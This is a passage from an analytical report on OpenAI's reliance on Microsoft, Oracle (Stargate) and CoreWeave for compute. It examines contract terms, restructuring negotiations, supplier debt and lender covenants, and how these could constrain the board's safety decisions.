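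Most of the evidence for these findings is missing from the published text because the companies asked the authority to remove confidential material. One piece of that evidence is a strategy document that Microsoft's senior managers prepared in August 2023, less than three months before the board dismissed Altman. According to the authority, it indicates that Microsoft was in a position to affect OpenAI's supply of compute, but the verb that describes how is blacked out. The missing verb could be "limit", "delay" or "prioritise", which would have very different consequences for OpenAI.

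OpenAI's evidence is just as hard to assess, because none of the four points it made about compute in this part of the decision is readable. Readers also cannot see what share of OpenAI's computing the API accounted for, so they cannot tell how much of its business the January changes left tied to Azure.

According to the published text, something Microsoft had done, which is again blacked out, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds. Microsoft could have caused this commercial harm simply by enforcing its exclusive contract.

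The authority's conclusion deserves weight because its officials read the full documents, including internal papers that neither company wrote for a regulator. But the published version does not reveal whether Microsoft ever threatened to slow OpenAI's supply or merely could have done so. The authority also examined who determined OpenAI's commercial policy, not whether Microsoft's position affected the board's decisions on safety or on releasing models, so any conclusion about those decisions would be an inference.

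### The restructuring and Microsoft's approval

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which required Microsoft's consent. GeekWire reported that Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, acknowledged at the Musk trial that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in the for-profit and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions.

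Musk's lawyers argued that these rights amounted to control. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought this was a poor argument because Wetter also testified that all the limited partners (the outside investors in the for-profit) had rights over major decisions. Neither report gives the voting rule, but Wetter's statements are compatible if investors voted in proportion to their money, since every investor would then have a vote but Microsoft's could decide the outcome.

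Microsoft also had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold OpenAI's technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). These rights did not give Microsoft the power to run OpenAI. They probably mattered little in most years, but they became very important once OpenAI wanted to replace its whole corporate structure.

In October 2024, two months before it announced its restructuring plan, OpenAI told the Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to gain more influence. The authority classed Microsoft's right as an ordinary protection for a financial investor, but added that the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence.

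Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. This is weak evidence that its approval right did not matter, because a company that expects a refusal may drop a plan before asking, and an investor can demand concessions in return for approval.

Microsoft had no deadline in the talks, but OpenAI stood to lose significant funding if Microsoft's consent came after SoftBank's end-of-2025 deadline, as Verdict reported. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to walk away and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, according to Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). Microsoft would stay only if OpenAI offered terms at least as good as that contract's, according to Techzine's *Microsoft ready to abandon negotiations with OpenAI over billion dollar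 alliance*. The people who described this position also said that Microsoft was negotiating in good faith.

Microsoft's threat to walk away was believable, but it was OpenAI's largest investor, so a funding crisis there would have damaged its own investment. Microsoft also wanted access that only a new deal could provide, because its contract ended in 2030 and its licence did not cover AGI. Tech Monitor reported that Microsoft seemed willing to take a smaller stake in exchange for access to the technology after 2030.

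Looking for leverage of their own, OpenAI executives considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters (Nishant, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI executives weigh antitrust accusation against Microsoft, WSJ reports*). They discussed asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign at the same time. The report describes these discussions but no filed complaint.

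An antitrust complaint was unlikely to help OpenAI meet a deadline six months away. The British competition authority had taken 15 months just to decide that it had no jurisdiction. OpenAI would also have been attacking Microsoft, whose signature it needed. But an investigation could have harmed Microsoft far more than losing one partnership, since regulators might have looked at the rest of its cloud business, and a report that OpenAI was considering a complaint may have helped OpenAI even without a filing.

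It is hard to say how strong the legal case would have been. ChatGPT users later sued Microsoft over the requirement that OpenAI use only Azure, and a federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. OpenAI would have alleged a different injury, because it was the customer bound by the exclusive contract.

OpenAI's board had a more direct way to put pressure on Microsoft. Under the original agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI developed AGI, and the board could declare that this had happened. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* pointed out that the clause might let OpenAI leave the contract or help it in a renegotiation. Microsoft would surely have disputed a declaration made during a quarrel about shares, so the threat was weaker than the contract's wording suggested, but the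 nonprofit's directors could make it without another company's consent.

In June 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft still disagreed about money and cloud rights. OpenAI wanted Microsoft to take a 33% stake, give up its rights to future profits, and accept changes to the clauses that gave it exclusive rights to host OpenAI's models, according to Nishant and colleagues, who cite The Information. Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-OpenAI Has Discussed Accusing Microsoft Of Anticompetitive Behavior During Their Partnership-WSJ* (2025). On 11 September Microsoft (2025) published a joint statement that the companies had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. They signed the final agreement in October.

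### October 2025: what each side gave up

OpenAI announced the new terms on 28 October 2025. The main changes were these:

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | OpenAI can buy from anyone, and has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
| API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers |
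| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2030, without AGI | Until 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decides | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel must verify it |
| Microsoft's financial return | Capped | Ordinary stock without a cap |

OpenAI could now order a data centre from any company without first offering the business to Microsoft. It could also develop some products jointly with other companies and release certain models for anyone to download. Nadella explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud but still had to run its API on Azure. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether OpenAI and a software company such as Salesforce could train a model together and run it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella replied that they would have to use Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government.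 Microsoft and OpenAI dropped this restriction in April 2026.

Microsoft seems to have accepted a smaller stake in OpenAI than it had asked for. It received roughly 27%, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%, close to the 33% that OpenAI had reportedly proposed in June, though the two figures may not use the same base.

Microsoft did well on the other financial terms. In January 2023 Brad Smith had told Microsoft's board to expect a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to a memo shown at the trial. The new stake was already worth more than that on paper, and its value was not capped. Microsoft also keeps its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verifies AGI, although OpenAI can spread the payments over a longer period.

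It is harder to judge which company gained more when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in exchange for a $250 billion order. The order was some 70 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.5 billion, and OpenAI's announcement did not include a timetable. Microsoft could no longer choose among OpenAI's future orders, but it had often declined to use that right, letting Oracle, CoreWeave and Google take some of them, so the right was not worth very much. In return, it got a huge order that it could plan for. Nadella had said only that he did not want all of OpenAI's business, so the exchange fits his account better than the view that OpenAI forced Microsoft out.

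Microsoft's biggest gain was in the licence, which now gave it two more years of access to OpenAI's models and products and would no longer end when AGI arrived. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI kept its future consumer devices out of the licence, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods will end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

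Microsoft probably gained more in 2025 from OpenAI needing its consent to the restructuring than from its control of compute. No public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to slow OpenAI's compute supply during the talks, and it had little need to, because OpenAI would have lost money by waiting. But after the restructuring closed, Microsoft could not ask for further concessions in return for that consent.

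The agreement gave OpenAI's managers the freedom to choose their suppliers, but the nonprofit's directors lost the power to cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI on their own authority. That power had been one of the few ways the board itself could threaten its largest supplier with a serious loss. The expert panel is well justified, because a charity's directors should not be able to use a scientific judgement as leverage in negotiations, and Microsoft could hardly have accepted an uncapped stake in a company that might end its licence at will. In April 2026 the companies removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

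## Stargate and Oracle: one very large contract in place of another

On 21 January 2025, Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House. The same day, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute for a right of first refusal. The largest Stargate contract is between OpenAI and Oracle, a database company with a much smaller cloud business than Microsoft's. It is worth more than $300 billion, compared with $250 billion for the order OpenAI later placed with Microsoft's Azure.

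Microsoft could fund OpenAI's data centres from its Windows and Office profits, while Oracle has had to borrow heavily.

### Stargate: first a company, then a label

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank became chairman. The partners had not yet finished their agreements, so the $500 billion was still only a plan.

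The first site, in Abilene, Texas, predates the venture. The developer Crusoe began building it in mid-2024, with Oracle as its tenant. Ellison told reporters at the White House that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft loses status as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider* (2025).

By September 2025 the partners were using the name more loosely. In a joint announcement with OpenAI and Oracle, SoftBank (2025) called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". The three companies counted nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity under that name. Oracle's new sites came from an agreement it had made with OpenAI in July, and SoftBank and OpenAI were developing two more through a separate partnership. The total also included projects with CoreWeave, which was not one of the four founding investors. The companies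 did not attribute any of these sites to the venture they had announced in January, and they did not mention MGX.

Under the January plan, OpenAI would have part-owned and operated the data centres, with SoftBank responsible for raising the money. Under the July agreement, OpenAI is Oracle's customer and must pay Oracle for the computing.

SoftBank's part in the building programme also looks smaller than its title suggested. Its two sites were to reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, while Oracle's agreement covered up to 4.5 gigawatts. SoftBank has more influence as an investor in OpenAI than as a builder, but the deadline it attached to its 2025 investment lapsed once OpenAI restructured.

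### The sites in late 2026

Abilene is the most advanced site. By September 2026 Oracle had handed over six of its eight buildings, which hold 75% of the campus's capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. These figures come from 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's earnings call that month. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene. On 20 November Oracle called the campus "nearly complete".

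Eight buildings is fewer than the ten Ellison described. The September 2025 plan also included a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the campus. If Abilene is nearly complete without that expansion, Oracle has either dropped it or counts it separately.

The next site is in Shackelford County, also in Texas. Oracle said in November that it had all its permits there and would hand over the first racks of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks.

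Oracle's sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin are less certain. Analysts asked about delays at both during the September call. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, replied that construction was going well and that neither site would affect Oracle's forecasts for the year to May 2027. This assurance is narrow because a site due to earn little before June 2027 could open months late without changing those forecasts. Oracle was still applying for an air permit for the fuel cells that would power the New Mexico site, and was still working out the Wisconsin site's electricity supply with regulators. Magouyrk added that Oracle was building in many places and opened large sites in stages, so one late site would not leave a sudden gap. Simply Wall St's *Oracle’s OpenAI Concerns Put Massive AI Infrastructure Plans Under Scrutiny* also mentions a project in Michigan.

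SoftBank's two sites are in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. By September 2025 it had broken ground in Lordstown and planned to open the site in 2026. Its subsidiary SB Energy was to supply the power and basic infrastructure in Milam County.

Local politics may now delay some of these projects. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. Two days after the elections, OpenAI repeated a promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. It also promised "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if a project is late or cancelled. Those assurances will make it somewhat more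 expensive for OpenAI to abandon a site.

### The contract and who pays for each layer

In their joint announcement, the three companies valued the July 2025 agreement at more than $300 billion "over the next five years". That averages more than $60 billion a year, close to Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in May.

Oracle had given investors a different figure on 30 June 2025, when it disclosed a contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of Oracle's filings by capefearadvisors, points out that Oracle did not name the customer. The contract was probably an early version of the OpenAI deal. The companies may have enlarged it over the summer, or the $30 billion may be what OpenAI pays before all the sites are open. The dates don't match either, since five years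 from September 2025 end in 2030, and five years from June 2027 end in 2032. The $300 billion is therefore a better guide to the size of the commitment than to what OpenAI owes in any one year.

Oracle owns only part of what it rents to OpenAI. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) describes how it obtains data centres for its cloud business as a whole, and the OpenAI sites seem to follow the same pattern:

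| Layer | Who provides it | Who carries the cost until the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Mostly outside developers, on long leases to Oracle | The developers and their lenders during construction, then Oracle through rent |
| Electricity | Power companies, or generators on the site | Oracle, sometimes under long supply contracts |
| Chips and networks | Nvidia and other manufacturers | Oracle, unless the customer prepays or brings its own chips |
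| Operation | Oracle | Oracle |

Oracle's commitments to its suppliers run longer than its customer's commitments to Oracle. It warns investors that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price. If a customer leaves or can't pay, Oracle may still owe rent on a building it cannot fill on acceptable terms. Rising electricity prices also cut its profit on fixed-price customer contracts.

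### How much of Oracle's future depends on OpenAI

At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $638 billion in "remaining performance obligations", which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. This was up 363% from about $138 billion a year earlier. In its annual report, Oracle attributes the $500 billion increase to certain large cloud contracts but does not name the customers, which accounting rules allow.

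The best public estimate of OpenAI's share is more than 50%, from Bank of America analysts cited by SiliconANGLE. Half of $638 billion is $319 billion, which fits a contract of just over $300 billion.

OpenAI's share of Oracle's current sales is much smaller. No customer provided 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, an automated summary of the annual report, so OpenAI must have accounted for less than $6.7 billion. Oracle could lose that and remain a profitable database company. But it has already committed to buildings and chips for the much larger sales it expects. In September it forecast that about half of the order book would become revenue within three years.

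Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres and equipment in fiscal 2026, $5.7 billion more than it planned (Stan, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, 2026). Its operations generated $32 billion in cash, $23.7 billion less than this spending. It raised about $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity during the year (SentiSense, *Oracle Announces $40B Raise with OpenAI Supplier Ties*, 2026). For fiscal 2027 it forecast capital spending of $90–95 billion and said it would pay no more than $70 billion of this in cash itself.

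Oracle reported borrowings of about $108 billion in its accounts for November 2025, up from $92.6 billion six months earlier. That total excludes leases on buildings that are not yet ready. *Oracle Lease Commits*, an analysis by the credit research firm CreditSights, puts those leases at $248 billion, up from $100 billion a quarter earlier. Oracle will owe that rent over many years, but it is more than twice the company's borrowings.

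Not all of this is for OpenAI, because Oracle also supplies Meta and xAI. By June 2026 customers had prepaid for the chips or agreed to supply their own in contracts worth $75 billion, Verdict reported. The order book grew by another $26 billion in the following quarter, and the vast majority of the new contracts required no extra capital from Oracle, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. These terms limit Oracle's risk on new deals but do less to reduce its risk on the 2025 contract with OpenAI, which it was still raising money to fulfil in November 2026.

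### "Fully funded": the statement of November 2026

Investors had begun to doubt both companies. Oracle's shares fell about 4% in the spring of 2026 after reports that OpenAI had missed its user and revenue targets, according to finanzen.at's *Oracle Aktie*. They fell again in November, when Oracle announced it would raise $20 billion from bonds and new shares. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, took this as a sign that investors were growing wary of cloud companies that take on debt long before their AI revenue arrives.

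The terms were expensive. Oracle sold the shares at $116, 11.2% below the last closing price before the sale, and will pay 7% to 8.65% interest on the bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). S&P was expected to rate the bonds BBB-, one step above "junk", according to 金融界's Chinese-language article *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). A downgrade would matter because many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds.

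On 20 November Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It said the financing it had outlined to investors in October was in place, including "vendor financing", in which suppliers lend Oracle the price of their equipment or let it pay later. Any further talks with vendors were "just additional options". Oracle also dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary, without saying which reports it meant (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The wording suggests that Oracle expected a story claiming it still needed a deal with its suppliers to fulfill the contract. Its shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

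Oracle's claim is believable for the near term. The company had just raised $20 billion, and a listed company that misleads investors about its funding can expect lawsuits. However, its earlier forecasts about borrowing have been wrong. In March 2026 Oracle told investors that it expected to sell no more bonds that calendar year, but it sold $10 billion in November.

The statement also concerns only Oracle's ability to build and leaves out the risk that OpenAI can't pay. Oracle does not expect its free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028, between December 2027 and May 2028. If it raises no more capital before then, its plan relies on customers paying on time, and OpenAI is by far the largest. The longer-term forecast depends on OpenAI even more, because Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal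 2029, when OpenAI's payments should be near their peak.

### What Oracle could withhold, and how fast

Oracle could do the most immediate damage at Abilene, where it runs the machines and could in principle shut OpenAI out within hours. ChatGPT would probably keep running on Azure or another cloud, perhaps more slowly, but a training run would be much harder to move. Oracle is therefore probably a pivotal supplier for training OpenAI's most advanced models until OpenAI has another cluster of similar size. OpenAI would have been unable to operate without Microsoft in 2023, but it is less clear that the same is true of Oracle.

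A shutdown would hurt Oracle too. Oracle would have to keep paying rent and interest while its largest future customer stopped paying, and OpenAI would have a strong claim for breach of contract. At the contract's average of $60 billion a year, each month of suspended service would cost Oracle $5 billion in revenue. In fiscal 2026, all of Oracle's operations generated about $2.7 billion a month. OpenAI pays much less than the average today, so a shutdown would cost Oracle less now than in 2028, but it would frighten the investors who had just bought Oracle's bonds.

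Slow delivery would be safer for Oracle. New capacity depends on permits, power connections and chip shipments, and any of them can cause a real delay. If Oracle fitted out another customer's building first, OpenAI might struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate. The effect would take months to appear, but it could hold back a new model. But Oracle warns in its annual report that late deliveries can expose it to penalties. Each month of delay would also postpone its revenue, and Oracle has told investors when to expect that money.

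Oracle would be freer to threaten OpenAI if it could easily rent the same chips to somebody else. On the September call, Magouyrk said that customers had paid 20% more for every chip whose contract came up for renewal that quarter. Most of those chips were at least four years old, and 97.9% of Oracle's chips were in use. If OpenAI gave up a few thousand chips in that market, Oracle could quickly find another customer for them.

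Oracle would find it harder to resell several gigawatts, because few companies could use that much capacity and those that could have already ordered data centres of their own. OpenAI is also most likely to stop paying when demand for AI has weakened across the industry, so Oracle would be looking for new customers in a weak market. The renewal prices reflect strong demand in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what Oracle could charge after a failure at OpenAI.

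Oracle also lacks some of the leverage that Microsoft had in November 2023. It has the chips that OpenAI's staff would need but no licence to OpenAI's technology comparable to Microsoft's, so employees who joined Oracle would have to rebuild their work from scratch.

### What OpenAI could do to Oracle

If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle would still have the data centres and the debts, but not the revenue meant to pay for them. Oracle describes this danger in its annual report without naming a customer. It says that if a key customer cannot pay, Oracle "could be locked into multi-year commitments" for space it doesn't need, along with the financing for it. It adds that some of its customers may also have a lot of debt.

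Oracle could sue, but a court judgment is worth little against a company that has run out of money. Oracle could also keep the chips it owns and rent them out at a lower price. It would probably lose its investment-grade rating, since S&P had only one step left, and would then have to pay even more to refinance its older debt. Its database and software business would still earn money, so Oracle would not necessarily go bankrupt, but its shareholders would lose much of what they had paid for the AI expansion.

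OpenAI could also harm Oracle without defaulting, by ordering nothing beyond the current contract or by asking to take the capacity more slowly. The "up to" in "up to 4.5 gigawatts" suggests some flexibility in the final size, but Oracle counts the revenue as contracted, which suggests that OpenAI cannot simply cancel. OpenAI would need Oracle's agreement to pay later.

Oracle would have good reason to accept a modest delay in payment, since it would lose more if OpenAI failed, and OpenAI's managers know how much of Oracle's growth depends on their company. Large delays would be harder to accept because Oracle has its own bills to pay, and its lenders may have contractual rights that limit what it can concede.

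### How a dependent supplier can still put pressure on the board

Oracle therefore has little reason to threaten to leave. It has already spent or promised to spend the money, and most of what it has built is useful only if someone rents it on a huge scale. If Oracle left, it would lose the income that pays for those commitments. OpenAI's managers would know that, so they would believe the threat only if OpenAI had already stopped paying.

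But the debts that make Oracle unlikely to leave also give it a strong interest in how much OpenAI spends. If the Foundation's safety committee held back a new model for six weeks, OpenAI would still owe Oracle for the capacity it has reserved, so Oracle would have no reason to object. If the board instead stopped OpenAI from training larger models for two years, the company would need less compute and might find it harder to raise money. Oracle would then have reason to worry about the payments from 2028 onwards and any later orders.

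Oracle could oppose such a decision without restricting OpenAI's supply of compute. It would be within its rights to refuse to reschedule the payments, demand more money in advance or warn OpenAI's other investors that the company might not meet its obligations. A pause for safety would reduce Oracle's income just as much as a fall in demand, so Oracle would not need to know why OpenAI wanted to spend less.

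Oracle would probably make its case against a slowdown to OpenAI's managers, who negotiate with it every day. The directors would hear about it when management told them what a slowdown would cost. They might see only a forecast that OpenAI could not pay its bills if it slowed down, and never receive a threat from Oracle itself.

The directors have some protection. OpenAI's safety rule would allow them to ignore losses to Oracle and to OpenAI's own stockholders, and Oracle would rather renegotiate than see its biggest customer collapse. A determined board could use that fear to win easier terms, but it would have to risk OpenAI's survival, and Oracle had promised its own investors the same money.

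The board's formal powers are of little help when OpenAI signs a compute contract, which is when they would be most useful. The Foundation's vetoes do not cover that decision. The directors can still order a pause later, but by then OpenAI will owe the supplier for the capacity even if it goes unused.

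## CoreWeave: how a supply contract brings in lenders

The chip-rental company CoreWeave has contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion, less than a tenth of the value of Oracle's. Oracle borrows mostly against the credit of the whole company, but CoreWeave sets up subsidiaries that borrow against particular customer contracts. Banks that lend this way want a say over any change to the contract whose payments will repay them, so OpenAI's agreement with one supplier also ties it to lenders it did not choose. CoreWeave's stock market filings include redacted copies of some of these agreements.

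### Three contracts in 2025

CoreWeave and OpenAI signed their first contract, worth up to $11.9 billion, on 7 March 2025, six weeks after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. They added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September. CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI would use the September order to train its most advanced models. The first contract runs to October 2030, according to a CoreWeave filing quoted on the web page *Primary documents*, and the September order runs to May 2031.

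In the March contract, CoreWeave also agreed to issue OpenAI $350 million of stock, which made OpenAI a shareholder. The stock was worth about 3% of the contract's value, so it was closer to a discount than a source of influence over CoreWeave.

Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's $5.1 billion revenue in 2025, according to CoreWeave's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). No other customer reached 10%, so OpenAI accounted for less than about $510 million. OpenAI's second supplier could hardly have survived in its existing form without Microsoft's orders. The two customers also needed the same chips and buildings, so CoreWeave might have had to choose between them if it ran short.

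CoreWeave has since become less dependent on Microsoft. Hu (2025), in *CoreWeave expands OpenAI pact with new $6.5 billion contract*, reported that CoreWeave's chief executive called the autumn of 2025 "the quarter of diversification". Meta placed an order worth up to $14.2 billion that September. By the first quarter of 2026 CoreWeave had a backlog of $99.4 billion, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. OpenAI's 2025 contracts make up at most 23% of that, a much smaller share than at Oracle.

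Investors still treat CoreWeave as exposed to OpenAI. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to figures collected in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Neither company filed anything about OpenAI that day.

### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

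Most of CoreWeave's customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. That makes the income predictable enough to borrow against. In July 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan, led by Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG, to buy and maintain the equipment for a long-term agreement with OpenAI.

The lenders changed the terms of that loan on 31 December 2025. The document that records the changes, CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), shows how the arrangement works:

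1. CoreWeave signed the March contract with OpenAI and then assigned it to a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. V.
2. That subsidiary and another, Co. VII, are the borrowers. They draw the loan in instalments to pay for chips and servers.
3. U.S. Bank holds the collateral on behalf of the lenders, and CoreWeave itself is the guarantor. A holding company has also made a pledge, almost certainly of its shares in Co. VII.
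4. OpenAI's payments go to the borrowers, which use them to repay the loan.

CoreWeave has borrowed in the same way for other customers. In March 2026 it disclosed an $8.5 billion loan to fund equipment for a single contract with an unnamed customer (CoreWeave, 2026), and in May it disclosed another for $3.1 billion (CoreWeave, 2026).

A further $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 was riskier for the lenders. Under the earlier loans, the customer contracts lasted at least until the debt was due. The August loan runs for about five years, and its term is not matched to the length of the contracts, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by CoreWeave's law firm. If a contract ends before the loan is due, CoreWeave will have to rent the same chips to someone else to repay the loan.

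### Late deliveries and late payments

The lenders to the OpenAI project check its income every month. They add up what the borrowers have billed OpenAI over the past three months and divide the total by what their financial model projected. The ratio must be at least 0.85. If OpenAI's $11.9 billion were spread evenly over five years, the projection would be about $600 million a quarter. Bills of $450 million would give a ratio of 0.75, and CoreWeave would have to put in $60 million of its own money to reach 0.85.

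This test mainly detects late deliveries by CoreWeave, because a bill counts even if OpenAI has not paid it. A second test, which starts in October 2027, is more sensitive to late payment. It requires the borrowers' income to be at least 1.4 times what they owe on the loan. The borrowers must also keep a cash reserve, currently $100 million.

The gap between the two start dates may reflect how long OpenAI has to pay. The first test compares each quarter's bills with the cash projected for a year later, "on a net 360 basis". "Net 360" normally means that a bill is due after 360 days. If those are OpenAI's terms, CoreWeave is giving it a year's credit. The payment terms are in an order form that CoreWeave has not published.

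When the project fails the first test, the lenders turn first to CoreWeave, not OpenAI. Until 28 October 2026, CoreWeave could cover a shortfall with its own money every month, but since then it can do so in at most three months out of any four. If it can't or won't cover a shortfall, the borrowers are in default. The amendment leaves the consequences to the original loan agreement. Lenders in this kind of deal can usually withhold further instalments, demand immediate repayment and seize the collateral.

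Even then, the lenders would have little reason to cut OpenAI off, because its payments are their best way to get their money back. They would probably look for another company to run the machines under the same contract. OpenAI would be at more risk if the lenders stopped the instalments before CoreWeave had finished installing the chips, because it would be waiting for capacity that nobody was paying to complete.

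CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, shows OpenAI's own duties more clearly. It governs the September order, not the March contract behind the loan, but the companies negotiated it only two months after that contract, so the terms are probably similar. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its bills at any point in the next four months. If OpenAI leaves an undisputed bill unpaid after a notice period, CoreWeave can suspend the service. OpenAI owes nothing for the period of suspension, so CoreWeave would lose income it needs to repay its own lenders.

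A credit downgrade would endanger OpenAI less than it would Oracle. *Primary documents* describes OpenAI as unrated, and neither the May agreement nor the loan amendment has a visible clause tied to its credit rating. The four-month warning partly serves the purpose of such a clause, because it would alert CoreWeave to trouble before OpenAI missed a payment. CoreWeave would probably have to pass that warning on to the banks.

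### The banks' say over changes to the contract

The lenders' influence is clearest when OpenAI wants to renegotiate. The borrowers may not agree to a change in a material contract if it would significantly harm the lenders. Other changes that are material to the lenders need the consent of Morgan Stanley and MUFG, as long as each bank keeps more than half of its original share of the loan. The banks may not withhold that consent unreasonably. The amendment does not list the material contracts, but the OpenAI contract must be among them, since it provides the money to repay the loan.

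Suppose OpenAI's board stopped the company from training larger models, and managers then asked CoreWeave to postpone a year of payments. CoreWeave might agree in order to keep a large customer. But the banks could reasonably refuse if the delay left the borrowers short of money to repay the loan, and they don't share CoreWeave's interest in winning OpenAI's next order. Like Oracle, the banks wouldn't need to object to the board's decision, because they could insist on the original payment schedule.

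The banks have agreed to changes before. The December 2025 amendment accompanied the second revision of OpenAI's order since the companies had restated it. CoreWeave redacted what changed, but the context points to late construction. It had announced in November that an outside developer was behind schedule on some of its data centres, and the amendment required monthly progress updates until May 2026, which CoreWeave had to try to get an on-site construction consultant to confirm. The lenders seem to have been flexible about a delay that left OpenAI's total commitment intact, but they might be less flexible if a customer wanted to pay less.

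The lenders also tightened their control in return. Before each new instalment, an officer of the borrower must now certify something about the terms of OpenAI's revised order. The details are also redacted, so it is unclear whether anything OpenAI does could stop the lending.

### Ways out of the CoreWeave contract

The May 2025 agreement gives OpenAI no visible right to cancel because it no longer wants the capacity. Either company can terminate if the other commits a serious breach and does not fix it in time, or becomes the subject of insolvency proceedings. OpenAI can also cancel an individual order, while its other orders continue, if an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a power failure or a government restriction, disrupts the service for 30 days in a row.

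If CoreWeave terminated the contract because OpenAI had not paid, OpenAI would owe it a sum that the published text leaves out. CoreWeave would have to use its "best efforts" to sell the servers or transfer them to other customers, and deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owed. A quick resale would make default much cheaper for OpenAI. Verdict reported that Nvidia, which owns part of CoreWeave, has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell elsewhere. That promise would not necessarily cover the full price OpenAI had agreed to pay.

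CoreWeave has few grounds for turning the machines off while OpenAI is paying. It can suspend the service to obey a court or regulator, for maintenance both companies have agreed to, or because of an event beyond its control. If OpenAI or its users break the law or violate CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave can claim compensation but can't terminate. After most terminations it must keep the service running for a transition period, which would give OpenAI time to move its work. These terms protect OpenAI's directors quite well against the threat Microsoft could have made in 2023. CoreWeave could still break the contract, but it would have trouble finding a pretext.

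A key-person clause would let CoreWeave end the contract, or demand new terms, if a named executive left OpenAI. No such clause is public. Altman signed the May agreement, but nothing in its visible text depends on his staying, so the board could dismiss him again without giving CoreWeave a right to terminate.

The agreement deals with changes of ownership, mostly to OpenAI's advantage. Either company can transfer the whole contract in a merger, sale or corporate reorganisation without the other's consent. Those terms gave CoreWeave no power to hold up OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, whereas Microsoft's consent was very valuable. A partly redacted passage also bars OpenAI from unreasonably withholding consent to a change of control, which suggests that OpenAI has some say over who buys CoreWeave.

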